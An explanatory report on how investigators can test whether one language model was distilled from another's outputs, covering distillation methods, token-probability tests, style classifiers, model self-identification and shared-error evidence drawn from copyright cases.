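# Establishing whether one language model was distilled from another's outputs

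## What distillation is and what an investigator can examine

Distillation is training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer customers tools to do the same. The dispute concerns developers who distill a competitor's model without permission. In such cases, an investigator has to establish whether a particular student learned from a particular teacher.

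The question became pressing when companies and governments began accusing specific developers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distillation. In July, researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence for American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). In September, MeriTalk reports, three US agencies accused six developers of extracting text from American models since at least late 2024.

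### The forms of distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. The oldest form of distillation copies those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.07 to "Sydney" and 0.03 to everything else. Training adjusts the student until its probabilities at that position are close to the teacher's, usually by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$, where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. The sum is zero only when the two agree on every token. The student also learns from these probabilities that "Sydney" is the most likely wrong answer, which it could not learn from the correct answer alone.

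This form requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a developer has for its own models and for any model whose weights are public. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, associates access to a teacher's internals with authorized distillation and says that unauthorized distillers often have only the outputs.

The second form, fine-tuning on the teacher's text, requires only the teacher's outputs. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, define it in three steps. The developer starts with a base student $S_0$ and a set of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, then sends each prompt to the teacher $T$ to collect an answer $y_i = T(x_i)$. Finally, the developer trains $S_0$ on the pairs to raise the probability it gives to each token of each answer. In the Australian example, the student would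 get only the word "Canberra". A developer can also mix the teacher's text into the vast amounts of other material used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

Training on reasoning traces works the same way, except that the student also learns from the working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks in which students trained on exact traces outperformed students trained on summaries. Most developers of closed reasoning models therefore hide the traces, so would-be distillers may demand step-by-step working in the prompt, or submit a chain of reasoning and ask the teacher to improve it. Anthropic describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked its model Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished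 answer. The resulting reconstruction may differ from the hidden original, so an investigator who tests a student against the original trace could be using text the student never trained on.

The last form uses the teacher as a grader in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the student attempts a problem, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The student learns from its own attempts, and the teacher supplies only the scores. CNAS argues that a strong teacher is most useful when grading takes expertise, as in judging whether a program still works after conversion into another language. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics for reinforcement learning. In a variant that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer trains a second program, called a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's,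 and rewards the student when the discriminator mistakes its answers for the teacher's. The student's style moves closer to the teacher's, even though the student never trains on text the teacher wrote.

Teacher models also have smaller roles, such as filtering bad examples out of a dataset or writing practice problems. The important difference among all these uses, for an investigator, is whether the student's training data includes text the teacher generated.

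| Use of the teacher | What the student trains on | Teacher text in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching token probabilities | The teacher's probabilities at each position of some text | Only if the teacher wrote that text |
| Fine-tuning on answers | The answers | Yes |
| Training on reasoning traces | The traces, usually with the answers | Yes, and much more of it |
| Writing practice problems | The student's own attempts at them | Yes, as questions; the student does not learn to reproduce them |
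| Filtering data | Other people's text that the teacher approved | No |
| Grading | The student's own attempts, weighted by score | No, unless the developer also trains on the grader's written reasons |

Definitions of distillation differ on whether the lower rows count. Toner (2026), testifying to the US Senate, limited the term to generating outputs that serve as training data for another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* applies it to any systematic, unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning "to help train, reproduce, or improve another model", which includes grading. The wider sense is more useful here because it is the sense used in the accusations. But it means a charge of distillation can be true even if every test of the student for the teacher's text comes back negative.

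Reusing a model's weights is different from distilling it. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets and that determine what a model computes. A developer who obtains another model's weights can build on them directly, without prompting the model. Distillation does not require the teacher's weights, and it can be done between models of different makes and sizes. For example, Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, distilled a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba into a three-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Some models involve both weight reuse and distillation. DeepSeek made its openly published DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by starting with Alibaba's weights and training them on text generated by DeepSeek's R1. Proof that this model descends from Qwen would not show whether it was also distilled from R1.

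### What an investigator can get at

The student's training data would be the best evidence, but the accused developer holds it and has little reason to share it. Investigators therefore work with four more limited kinds of access.

Anyone with an account can send the student prompts and read its answers. With text alone, an investigator can compare style and mistakes, search for marks that the teacher's developer planted in advance, and run a cruder version of the statistical tests. Chen and Du give the student the opening of a text by the teacher, note which token the student would put next, compare it with the teacher's actual token, then move along one position and repeat. The share of matches is the token agreement. This measure loses a lot of information, because a student that assigns a probability of 0.45 to the teacher's token and 0.46 to another scores a miss, just as it would if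 it had assigned the teacher's token almost no probability.

Token probabilities provide information missing from that count. Some commercial interfaces return them, and anyone who can run a model can compute them. An investigator can use them to measure how likely the student is to produce each token of the teacher's text, given the text before it. The probabilities of tokens in the student's own answers are also informative. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a distilled model's answers to 20 questions from its distillation set with its answers to 20 others, and found far more tokens with a probability close to 1 in the answers to the distillation questions.

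Papers label these levels of access differently. Chen and Du reserve "black-box" for access to text alone and call access to probabilities "grey-box", while Rawat and colleagues call their method black-box although it needs probabilities from the student. Their scoring formula needs only text from the teacher, so they could include closed models such as Claude and OpenAI's o1 among the suspects. But in a trial on seven students of DeepSeek-R1, their method picked the correct teacher every time when it used R1's reasoning traces and never when it used R1's final answers alone. When a teacher's traces are hidden, its developer, who is usually the accuser, may therefore be the only party able to run the test properly.

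An investigator who has the student's weights can generate as much text and compute as many probabilities as needed. The accused company cannot cut off access or quietly change the model partway through the investigation. The investigator can also compare the student's parameters directly with another model's to check for weight reuse. The weights contain no list of the texts used in training, so for investigating distillation they mostly make the probability tests easier to run and repeat.

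The fourth kind of access is to usage records, which are held by the provider that serves the teacher. These can include prompts and answers, account and payment details, network addresses, and the pattern of requests over time. They can help show who received the teacher's text, but they don't record whether anyone later trained a model on it. They can also improve a test of the student. Chen and Du assume that the provider can identify the suspect's logged queries and use them as the test questions, so the investigator doesn't have to guess what the student trained on. They concede that this assumption may be hard to establish in practice.

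### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about distillation often conflate four questions: whether the student is similar to the teacher, whether its training data contained the teacher's text, whether its developer obtained that text directly from the teacher, and whether the text improved the student's performance.

Similarity is the easiest of the three to show, but it is the weakest basis for an accusation. Two models may resemble each other because they learned from the same public material, and the discriminator method produces resemblance without any teacher text in the student's data. Tests based on token probabilities are meant to answer the second question, whether the student was trained on the teacher's text. Even a clear positive result doesn't settle the third, whether the developer took that text from the teacher directly, because text by well-known models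 circulates on the web and in shared datasets, where a developer can pick it up second-hand. The third question is the one that matters for a breach of terms of service, which, according to Toner, is how the American companies framed their complaint.

Whether a lab extracted a model's outputs and whether it trained a particular model on them are separate questions, as events in 2026 show. In July, OpenAI's Greg Brockman praised Moonshot's new model Kimi K3 but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The earliest activity OpenAI had observed in the campaign it described that day was in the first week of July. Brockman was already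 commenting on the finished K3 by 22 July, two to three weeks later, so OpenAI's records of the campaign are weak evidence about what went into K3, whatever they prove about who extracted text.

The hardest question is how much distillation improves performance. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in an AI newsletter, treats this as the core issue. CNAS explains that a direct answer would require training the same model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the data nor the baseline model, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead infers that distillation helps, since competitive firms would be unlikely to go to such trouble otherwise. That is decent evidence that the firms expect a gain, but it doesn't show how large the gain is. CNAS also grants that Chinese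 models' relative strength in science and engineering is consistent with either distillation or a simple decision to put scarce resources there.

A positive test also doesn't show how much the student benefited. Rawat and colleagues trained small students on a teacher's answers and repeated their test every 16 examples. In all three cases they tried, the test identified the right teacher after only 32 examples, which is too few to make a model competitive. Conversely, a teacher that grades a student's answers may improve the student a great deal without contributing any text to its training.

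### The statistical terms

Most of the tests start from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text. Suppose the teacher wrote three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09, and its natural logarithm is about −2.4. Another model that gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has a product of 0.018 and a log-likelihood of about −4.0. A value closer to zero means that the model gave the text a higher probability. Researchers usually divide by the number of tokens so that long texts don't score lower just because of their length. A high log-likelihood proves little by itself, because every model gives high probabilities to plain, predictable prose. Rawat and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the student that never trained on the teacher's text.

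A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a stated innocent hypothesis is true. Chen and Du calculate theirs by training 50 models that never learned from the teacher and ranking the suspect against them. If none of the 50 predicts the teacher's text as well as the suspect does, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02; if four of them do, it is 5/51, or about 0.10. The innocent hypothesis here is that the suspect has the same base model and training procedure as the 50 and, like them, learned from reference answers instead of the teacher. Because the calculation assumes this hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that the suspect is innocent.

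A p-value can look far more impressive than it is, depending on which innocent hypothesis it is tested against. Rawat and colleagues report values near $4 \times 10^{-121}$, which is the chance that one candidate out of four would come first on all of 200 prompts if the ranking were random. A value that small rules out luck, but the student could still have learned from a close relative of the named teacher that was not among the four candidates.

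The false positive rate is how often a test reports distillation where there was none. A test that flags one of 50 innocent models has a measured rate of 2%. The rate depends on the conditions as much as on the test. Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list of candidates to see whether their test would wrongly name another model. It did so for none of 19 students when they had tuned it on other students of the same teacher, but for five of 19 when they had not. Small trials also leave the true rate uncertain. If a test flags none of 50 innocent models, its true rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence.

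A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one model was distilled from the other than if it was not. If 80% of models distilled this way and 4% of other models would show a certain result, the ratio is 20. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 10 in favor of distillation should then raise them to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. The starting odds have to come from other evidence, such as usage records.

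Likelihood ratios from independent questions multiply, so many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. A ratio of 1.1 on a single question is almost no evidence, but 500 independent questions with that ratio would give a combined ratio of about $5 \times 10^{20}$. Chen and Du found a similar pattern with 500 questions. A single question barely separated distilled models from models that weren't distilled, but the total separated them completely. Real questions are not independent, since a model that happens to favor the teacher's phrasing on one will tend to favor it on the next. Chen and Du reach their verdict by comparing the total with the totals of models they trained themselves, rather than by interpreting it directly as a likelihood ratio.

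## Comparing writing style and self-identification

The easiest test for distillation compares the student's writing with the suspected teacher's. For this to work, language models must have recognizable styles, and a student must pick up the style of the text it trains on. There is good evidence for both, but identifying a specific model as the teacher is much harder.

### How a classifier recognizes a model's text

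A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category on a fixed list, here the models that might have written a text. Researchers send the same prompts to every model on the list and label each answer with the model that wrote it. They then convert each answer into numbers, called features, such as the count of a particular word, the number of headings or bullet points, or the frequency of a part-of-speech pattern. A part-of-speech pattern depends on grammar, not vocabulary, so "The old bridge collapsed" and "a new theory emerged" share the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, verb. During training, the program adjusts the weight it gives each feature until it assigns high probabilities to the correct models. For a new text, it outputs a probability for every model on the list. These probabilities add up to 1 even if none of the models wrote the text.

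Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 answers per model for training and 1,000 for testing. To build a classifier, they fine-tuned an existing language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, instead of picking features by hand. The classifier identified the correct model for 97.1% of the test answers, where guessing would score 20%. The method was less accurate on closely related models, scoring 59.8% on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

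Most of the signal is in word choice. When the researchers removed punctuation and formatting, accuracy was still 95.1%, and when they also shuffled the words, it was 88.9%. Even a simple classifier that counted only single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5%. ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". Formatting provides a separate signal. With every word replaced by a placeholder, leaving only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, accuracy was 73.1%.

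A distiller might try to hide the teacher's style by rewriting its text before training on it. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite models' answers, and could still identify which model wrote the original in 91.4% of cases after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarizing. So the models differ in content as well as wording. But the researchers trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, so an investigator who had only ordinary Claude answers to train on, and didn't know how the distiller had rewritten the teacher's text, would probably do worse.

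### From the writer to the teacher

Students inherit style from their teachers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models' answers apart 96.5% of the time before this training and 59.8% of the time afterwards, when guessing would give 50%. They also trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier then told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, though, the classifier learned from labeled examples of the students' own writing. An investigator doesn't know how the student was trained and has to infer it from the student's writing.

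In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to work out from a student model's output which of five candidate teachers had taught it. The student was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the teachers were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma2-9B. Each teacher produced training data for summarizing texts, answering multiple-choice questions and following general instructions. For the multiple-choice questions, the teacher wrote out reasoning that led to the correct answer, and the student trained on both.

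The researchers first tried plain text similarity. One measure compared word counts, and the other, BERTScore, also gave credit for words with similar meanings. Neither worked reliably. On a set of elementary science questions, a student of Llama3-8B had a higher BERTScore with Llama3-70B (0.71) than with its real teacher (0.65). Similarity alone gave an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.52. The AUC is the chance that a random correct match scores higher than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of the overlap probably came from the subject matter, because all the models were answering the same questions or summarizing the same articles. Rawat and colleagues also found that plain overlap was a weak baseline on real distilled models.

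Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is under a given model, did no better. It is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, so a lower value means a more expected text. Wadhwa and colleagues reasoned that a student's writing should have low perplexity under its teacher. Yet film-review summaries by Gemma's own student had high perplexity under Gemma. Perplexity also depends on how fluent the text is, and GPT-2 writes less fluently than all five teachers. It depends too on how confident the scoring model tends to be. Either effect could easily hide a faint inherited style.

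Part-of-speech templates did better. The researchers converted the teachers' outputs into sequences of grammatical tags and took the 50 most common four-tag sequences as templates. They trained a classifier to recognize each teacher by which templates appeared in its text, then applied it to the students' text. For comparison, they trained another classifier on sequences of one to four words. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

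| Dataset | Task | Word sequences | Part-of-speech templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DailyMail | News summaries | 58% | 60% |
| PubMed | Biomedical summaries | 68% | 71% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Film-review summaries | 44% | 54% |
| CommonsenseQA | Common-sense questions | 56% | 69% |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science questions | 48% | 51% |
| QuaRel | Questions about physical relationships | 50% | 59% |
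| Alpaca | General instructions | 56% | 55% |

The templates improved results by up to 13 percentage points over word sequences, but made no real difference on general instructions, the task most like ordinary chatbot use. Training a classifier instead of using a raw similarity score helped more than the templates did. The raw score counts every shared word, while a classifier learns which words separate the five teachers and gives little weight to the rest.

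Even at its best accuracy, 71%, the method named the wrong teacher in more than a quarter of cases. The conditions were also favorable, since each student had learned one task from one teacher, and that teacher was always among the candidates. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning, several teachers, or teachers that share training data could obscure the signal, and they call the practical implications of their accuracies "a bit unclear".

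### Family trees and similarity scores

The public argument over DeepSeek came to include family trees of models based on their writing style. Developer Sam Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* collects standardized outputs from many models and lists the words and phrases each one overuses. It then arranges the models in a tree in one of two ways. Hierarchical clustering joins the two models with the most similar lists, treats the pair as a single model, and repeats until every model is in the tree. Parsimony, a method from evolutionary biology, treats each phrase as a trait that a model has or lacks, and looks for the tree that explains the pattern with the fewest gains and losses of phrases.

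After DeepSeek updated its R1 model in May 2025, Paech observed that the new version tended to use words and expressions similar to those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI models' outputs to training on Gemini's. DeepSeek had not disclosed the source of its training data. Wiggers (2025) reported the finding in *DeepSeek may have used Google's Gemini to train its latest model* but cautioned that it was no "smoking gun".

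A change between two versions of a model is better evidence than a single resemblance, because the earlier version provides a baseline. Something about the new R1's training had probably changed, but the phrase lists can't show whether DeepSeek collected text from Gemini or found Gemini-like text elsewhere. The tree also assumes that each model inherits its phrases from a single line of ancestors. Biologists can use parsimony because species mostly inherit traits this way, but a language model can pick up phrases from several unrelated models at once. Both methods also give every model a nearest relative, even a model that learned from none of the others.

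*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare two models' answers to the same prompt and score their similarity in style, logic and content from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). Compared with GPT-4o, Qwen-Max scored 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. The researchers interpreted higher scores as more distillation. To check this, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model, and its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after the first pass through the data to 4.22 after the third. However, they trained it on the same data they used to score it.

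The results for models with documented teachers are a better check, and they count against the method. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's outputs. On mathematics problems, this student scored 3.78 against R1 and 3.76 against OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no documented role in its training. Google's Gemini 2.0 reasoning model scored 4.43 against o1-preview. If the scores measured distillation, they would be stronger evidence that Gemini was distilled from o1-preview than that DeepSeek's student was distilled from R1.

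### Models that give another model's name

In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. In one test covered by Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*, it did so in five of eight attempts. Such an answer does not by itself prove that a model was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, because a model has no record of its training to consult. It answers a question about its identity by generating likely text, based on its training data and any instructions the developer adds to the conversation. In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models what they were without such instructions. The models correctly identified their family but not their size tier or version.

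Language models commonly misidentify themselves. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked 27 models 77 questions about their identity and found confusion in seven. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In the largest survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, 38 of 102 models gave another model's name at least once in 56 queries. The rate of such answers was 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and 39% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

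Inferring distillation from the name a model gives itself can lead to implausible conclusions. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself as ChatGPT on one prompt and as DeepSeek on another. Li and colleagues cite reports that Google's Gemini-Pro, also asked in Chinese, claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin. The same reasoning used to conclude that Kimi was distilled from Claude would imply that Claude was distilled from DeepSeek and Gemini from Baidu's model.

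These answers can come innocently from the web, where text about and by ChatGPT is common. The pre-training data of OLMo-3, an open model, contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT, according to *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, another LessWrong post from 2026. The answers can also come from public datasets such as the original Alpaca dataset, which contains 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and UltraChat, which consists of ChatGPT dialogues. When the Chinese company iFlytek faced claims that its Spark model was a relabeled ChatGPT, it blamed common training datasets that included links to OpenAI.

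Models also make things up. In the *Just Ask* survey, Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI" as its developer, an answer no other model gave. Li and colleagues concluded that hallucination, the generation of plausible but false statements, was also the cause in their sample. They argued that each confused model could not be a copy of the model it claimed to be, since the two used parts of speech in different proportions. That is reasonable evidence against relabeling, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a student can learn from a teacher's text and still write differently, especially if it also trained on a lot of other material. Li and colleagues also assumed from the start that the developers were acting in good faith.

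*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* tested the causes of self-identification by fine-tuning models on other models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every example that mentioned a model or a lab. Before fine-tuning, the base version of OLMo-3-32B identified as a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers and as Claude in 4.0%. Training on human-written answers alone raised the GPT share to 45.5%, while training on GPT-4o's answers raised it to 70.5%. Training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers raised the Claude share to 52.8%, compared with 2.8% after training on the human answers.

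The researchers attribute the effect to the base model having already learned from the web to associate Claude's style with its name. When they rewrote the Sonnet answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tried. Answers from GPT-5.5, whose style is less common in older web text, produced little effect. When the fine-tuned models named a specific version, it was usually an older, more famous model from the teacher's family, so the name is a poor guide to which version supplied the text.

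From these figures, we can roughly estimate how strongly a mistaken name suggests distillation. OLMo-3-32B was only about 1.5 times as likely to name GPT after training on GPT-4o's text as after training on human text, but about 19 times as likely to name Claude after training on Claude's text. Naming a less common model is therefore much better evidence than naming ChatGPT. But these ratios come from one model and a single training run per teacher, and the baseline rate of naming Claude will rise as more of its text reaches the web. The researchers call direct questions about identity weak evidence.

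A correct name is even weaker evidence that a model was not distilled, because a developer can easily train away a wrong one. Lee and colleagues used software that repeatedly rewrote questions about identity to find wordings that made a model misidentify itself. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B claimed to be another known model about 21% of the time. The version trained to follow instructions did so 0.1% of the time, although both share the same pre-training. Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained heavily on GPT-generated data, yet it mostly named Microsoft, sometimes in collaboration with OpenAI. After many reports that Kimi called itself Claude, RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (July 2026) reported that it had stopped.

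### Recognizing an author and identifying a teacher

A style classifier works best on text from the models it was trained on. To test it on unfamiliar models, Sun and colleagues took their five chat models and Phi-4, left out one at a time, and trained a classifier on the other five. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, although Phi-4 learned from GPT's text. The classifier picks the most similar style among the models it was trained on. Because similarity is symmetric, a match doesn't show which model was the teacher, and two students of the same teacher may also resemble each other.

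*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retested the part-of-speech classifier on more realistic students. These were two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and twelve that others had made by training those two further. On mathematics prompts, the classifier identified R1 as the teacher of nine of the twelve. On conversation prompts, it did so for only one. A separate trial with 19 students removed the true teacher from the list of candidates and let the classifier name a teacher only above a minimum level of confidence. The classifier still named a wrong teacher for 11 students on mathematics prompts, but for none on conversation prompts.

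Their own method, SCOUT, is meant to correct for some models' styles being close to every model's. It averages each candidate's part-of-speech patterns into a profile and discards the patterns that all candidates use at similar rates. It then calculates a score for each candidate, $Z = \frac{1}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\delta_i - \mu_i)$, where $\delta_i$ is the distance between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and the candidate's profile, $\mu_i$ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that profile, and $\sigma$ is the spread of those distances. A low score means the student is closer to this candidate's profile than the other candidates are. If the lowest score isn't clearly below the next lowest, SCOUT doesn't identify a teacher.

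SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve descendants, in both mathematics and conversation. In the trial with 19 students, it identified the right teacher for 18 in mathematics and 15 in conversation, and it named no teacher when the true one was missing. These results are much better, and the method needs only text. But the twelve descendants come from just two parents and share one teacher, so they are far from twelve independent successes. With no false identifications among 19 students, the true rate could still be nearly 15%, at 95% confidence. SCOUT's accuracy also depends on the threshold the investigator sets for naming a teacher. When Jang and colleagues set it without any examples from the teacher in question, correct decisions in mathematics fell from 74 to 58 out of 76.

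Further training can also erase the signal, and Jang and colleagues warn that a negative result does not show that a developer never used a teacher's text. They do not consider a positive result conclusive either. When they added close relatives of the teacher to the list of candidates, SCOUT became much worse at identifying the teacher. Distillation creates such relatives, so a model trained only on the answers of one of R1's students could test positive for R1.

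## Shared mistakes and inherited quirks

A shared mistake can be much more specific evidence of a particular teacher model than writing style, which is a poor guide because many models write alike. Two people working separately may well reach the same right answer, but there are usually many ways to be wrong, so the same odd error in both people's work suggests that one copied the other. Courts have reasoned this way in copyright cases for more than a century.

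### The common-errors argument

In *George T. Bisel Co. v. Welsh* (1904), a federal court in Pennsylvania compared two digests of state law that Frank Brightly had compiled several years apart. The company that owned the earlier digest had sued over the later one. Both contained the same eleven wrong page references, including one that gave page 48 for an act on page 438. They also shared an inconsistency in a list of 54 amended acts, where 15 citations gave the page on which the whole act began and 39 gave the page of the relevant clause, for no apparent reason.

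Brightly replied that the same person working from the same statutes would naturally produce nearly the same book. The judge accepted that Brightly had done some original work, but thought it improbable that he would repeat the same errors five or six years later. The judge wrote that shared errors were "one of the surest tests of copying" in such a case. He granted a preliminary injunction, which left Brightly free to offer a better explanation at the final hearing.

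A federal court in Minnesota applied the same reasoning to software in *EF Johnson Co. v. Uniden Corp. of America* (1985). Uniden's engineers admitted taking apart E.F. Johnson's code while designing a compatible two-way radio. Some similarity was unavoidable because the radios had to recognize the same synchronization signal, so the court focused on features that compatibility did not require. Both programs contained three useless instructions left over from a feature that E.F. Johnson had abandoned. They also shared a bug that blocked calls to every dispatcher on a base station when only one was busy, and they arranged an error-checking table in the same one of 32 possible ways. The court considered whether the two teams could have made the same mistakes independently and found copying more likely, though this too was a preliminary ruling.

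### The argument in numbers

Balganesh and Menell (2022), in *Proving Copying*, express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, $P(E \mid \text{copying}) / P(E \mid \text{no copying})$, where $E$ is the evidence. Their explanation in words reverses the terms, giving the probability of copying given the evidence. That probability also depends on the odds of copying before this evidence is considered. Those odds were high in Uniden's case because its engineers had admitted studying the code.

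If a copier would certainly keep the arrangement of the error-checking table, and an independent engineer would be equally likely to choose any of the 32 possible arrangements, the likelihood ratio is 32. Suppose, for illustration, that an independent team had one chance in 50 of writing the same bug and one in 200 of including the same useless instructions. If the three coincidences are independent, the combined ratio is 32 × 50 × 200, or 320,000.

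Suppose there is a 5% chance that both teams innocently adapted the same published program, which contained all three features. The probability of the evidence without copying rises to just over 0.05, so the ratio falls to just under 20. Finding a hundred more shared errors from that program would not raise the ratio above 20, because the teams' use of the program would explain those errors too.

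The Minnesota court had evidence against a common source, at least for the table. Uniden argued that such tables had long been in general scientific use, but the court found that an E.F. Johnson engineer had generated this one from pseudorandom sequences. Language models, by contrast, nearly always have a common source, because their developers train them on much of the same web text.

### How often models make the same mistake

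*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It used answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. The other, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options.

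If models chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree 33% of the time on HELM and 12.7% on Hugging Face. On average, they actually agreed 60% and 42% of the time. Agreement was above chance for 97.5% of model pairs on HELM and for every pair on Hugging Face.

Family relationships explain some of this. In a statistical model of the Hugging Face results, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had earlier used correlated wrong answers to build a taxonomy of models. Accuracy also matters, and it mattered more on HELM, where sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Two models there that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Two strong models may therefore agree often only because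 both are accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 49% of questions and would share a wrong answer on 3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they agree on 60%, CAPA is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. A CAPA of zero would mean that they agree no more than expected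 by chance.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Shared training data is an obvious cause of shared mistakes. If the web repeats a misconception often enough, models from unrelated companies will learn it. Greater accuracy can also make models' mistakes more alike. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, a weak model may guess among all three, while a stronger one may rule out two implausible options and choose the plausible one. Two strong models that both fail would then give the same answer. And if the answer key is wrong, good models that answer correctly will be marked as making the same mistake.

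Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the trend, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and distillation could explain some of it. Comparing models from different developers rules out cases where a company distilled its own models, but not cases where it distilled a competitor's or trained on public datasets of ChatGPT's answers. The comparison models in these studies are therefore not known to be free of distillation.

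The value of shared errors as evidence depends heavily on these rates. Suppose that a suspected student and its alleged teacher both miss 100 four-option questions and give the same wrong answer to 70, and that we expect a real student to match its teacher 70% of the time. If unrelated models matched a third of the time, each match would have a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.33, or 2.1, and each mismatch 0.30/0.67, or 0.45. The combined likelihood ratio would be $2.1^{70} \times 0.45^{30}$, about 1.4 trillion. If unrelated models instead matched 60% of the time, the HELM average, the ratios would be 1.17 for a match and 0.75 for a mismatch, and the combined ratio would be about 9.

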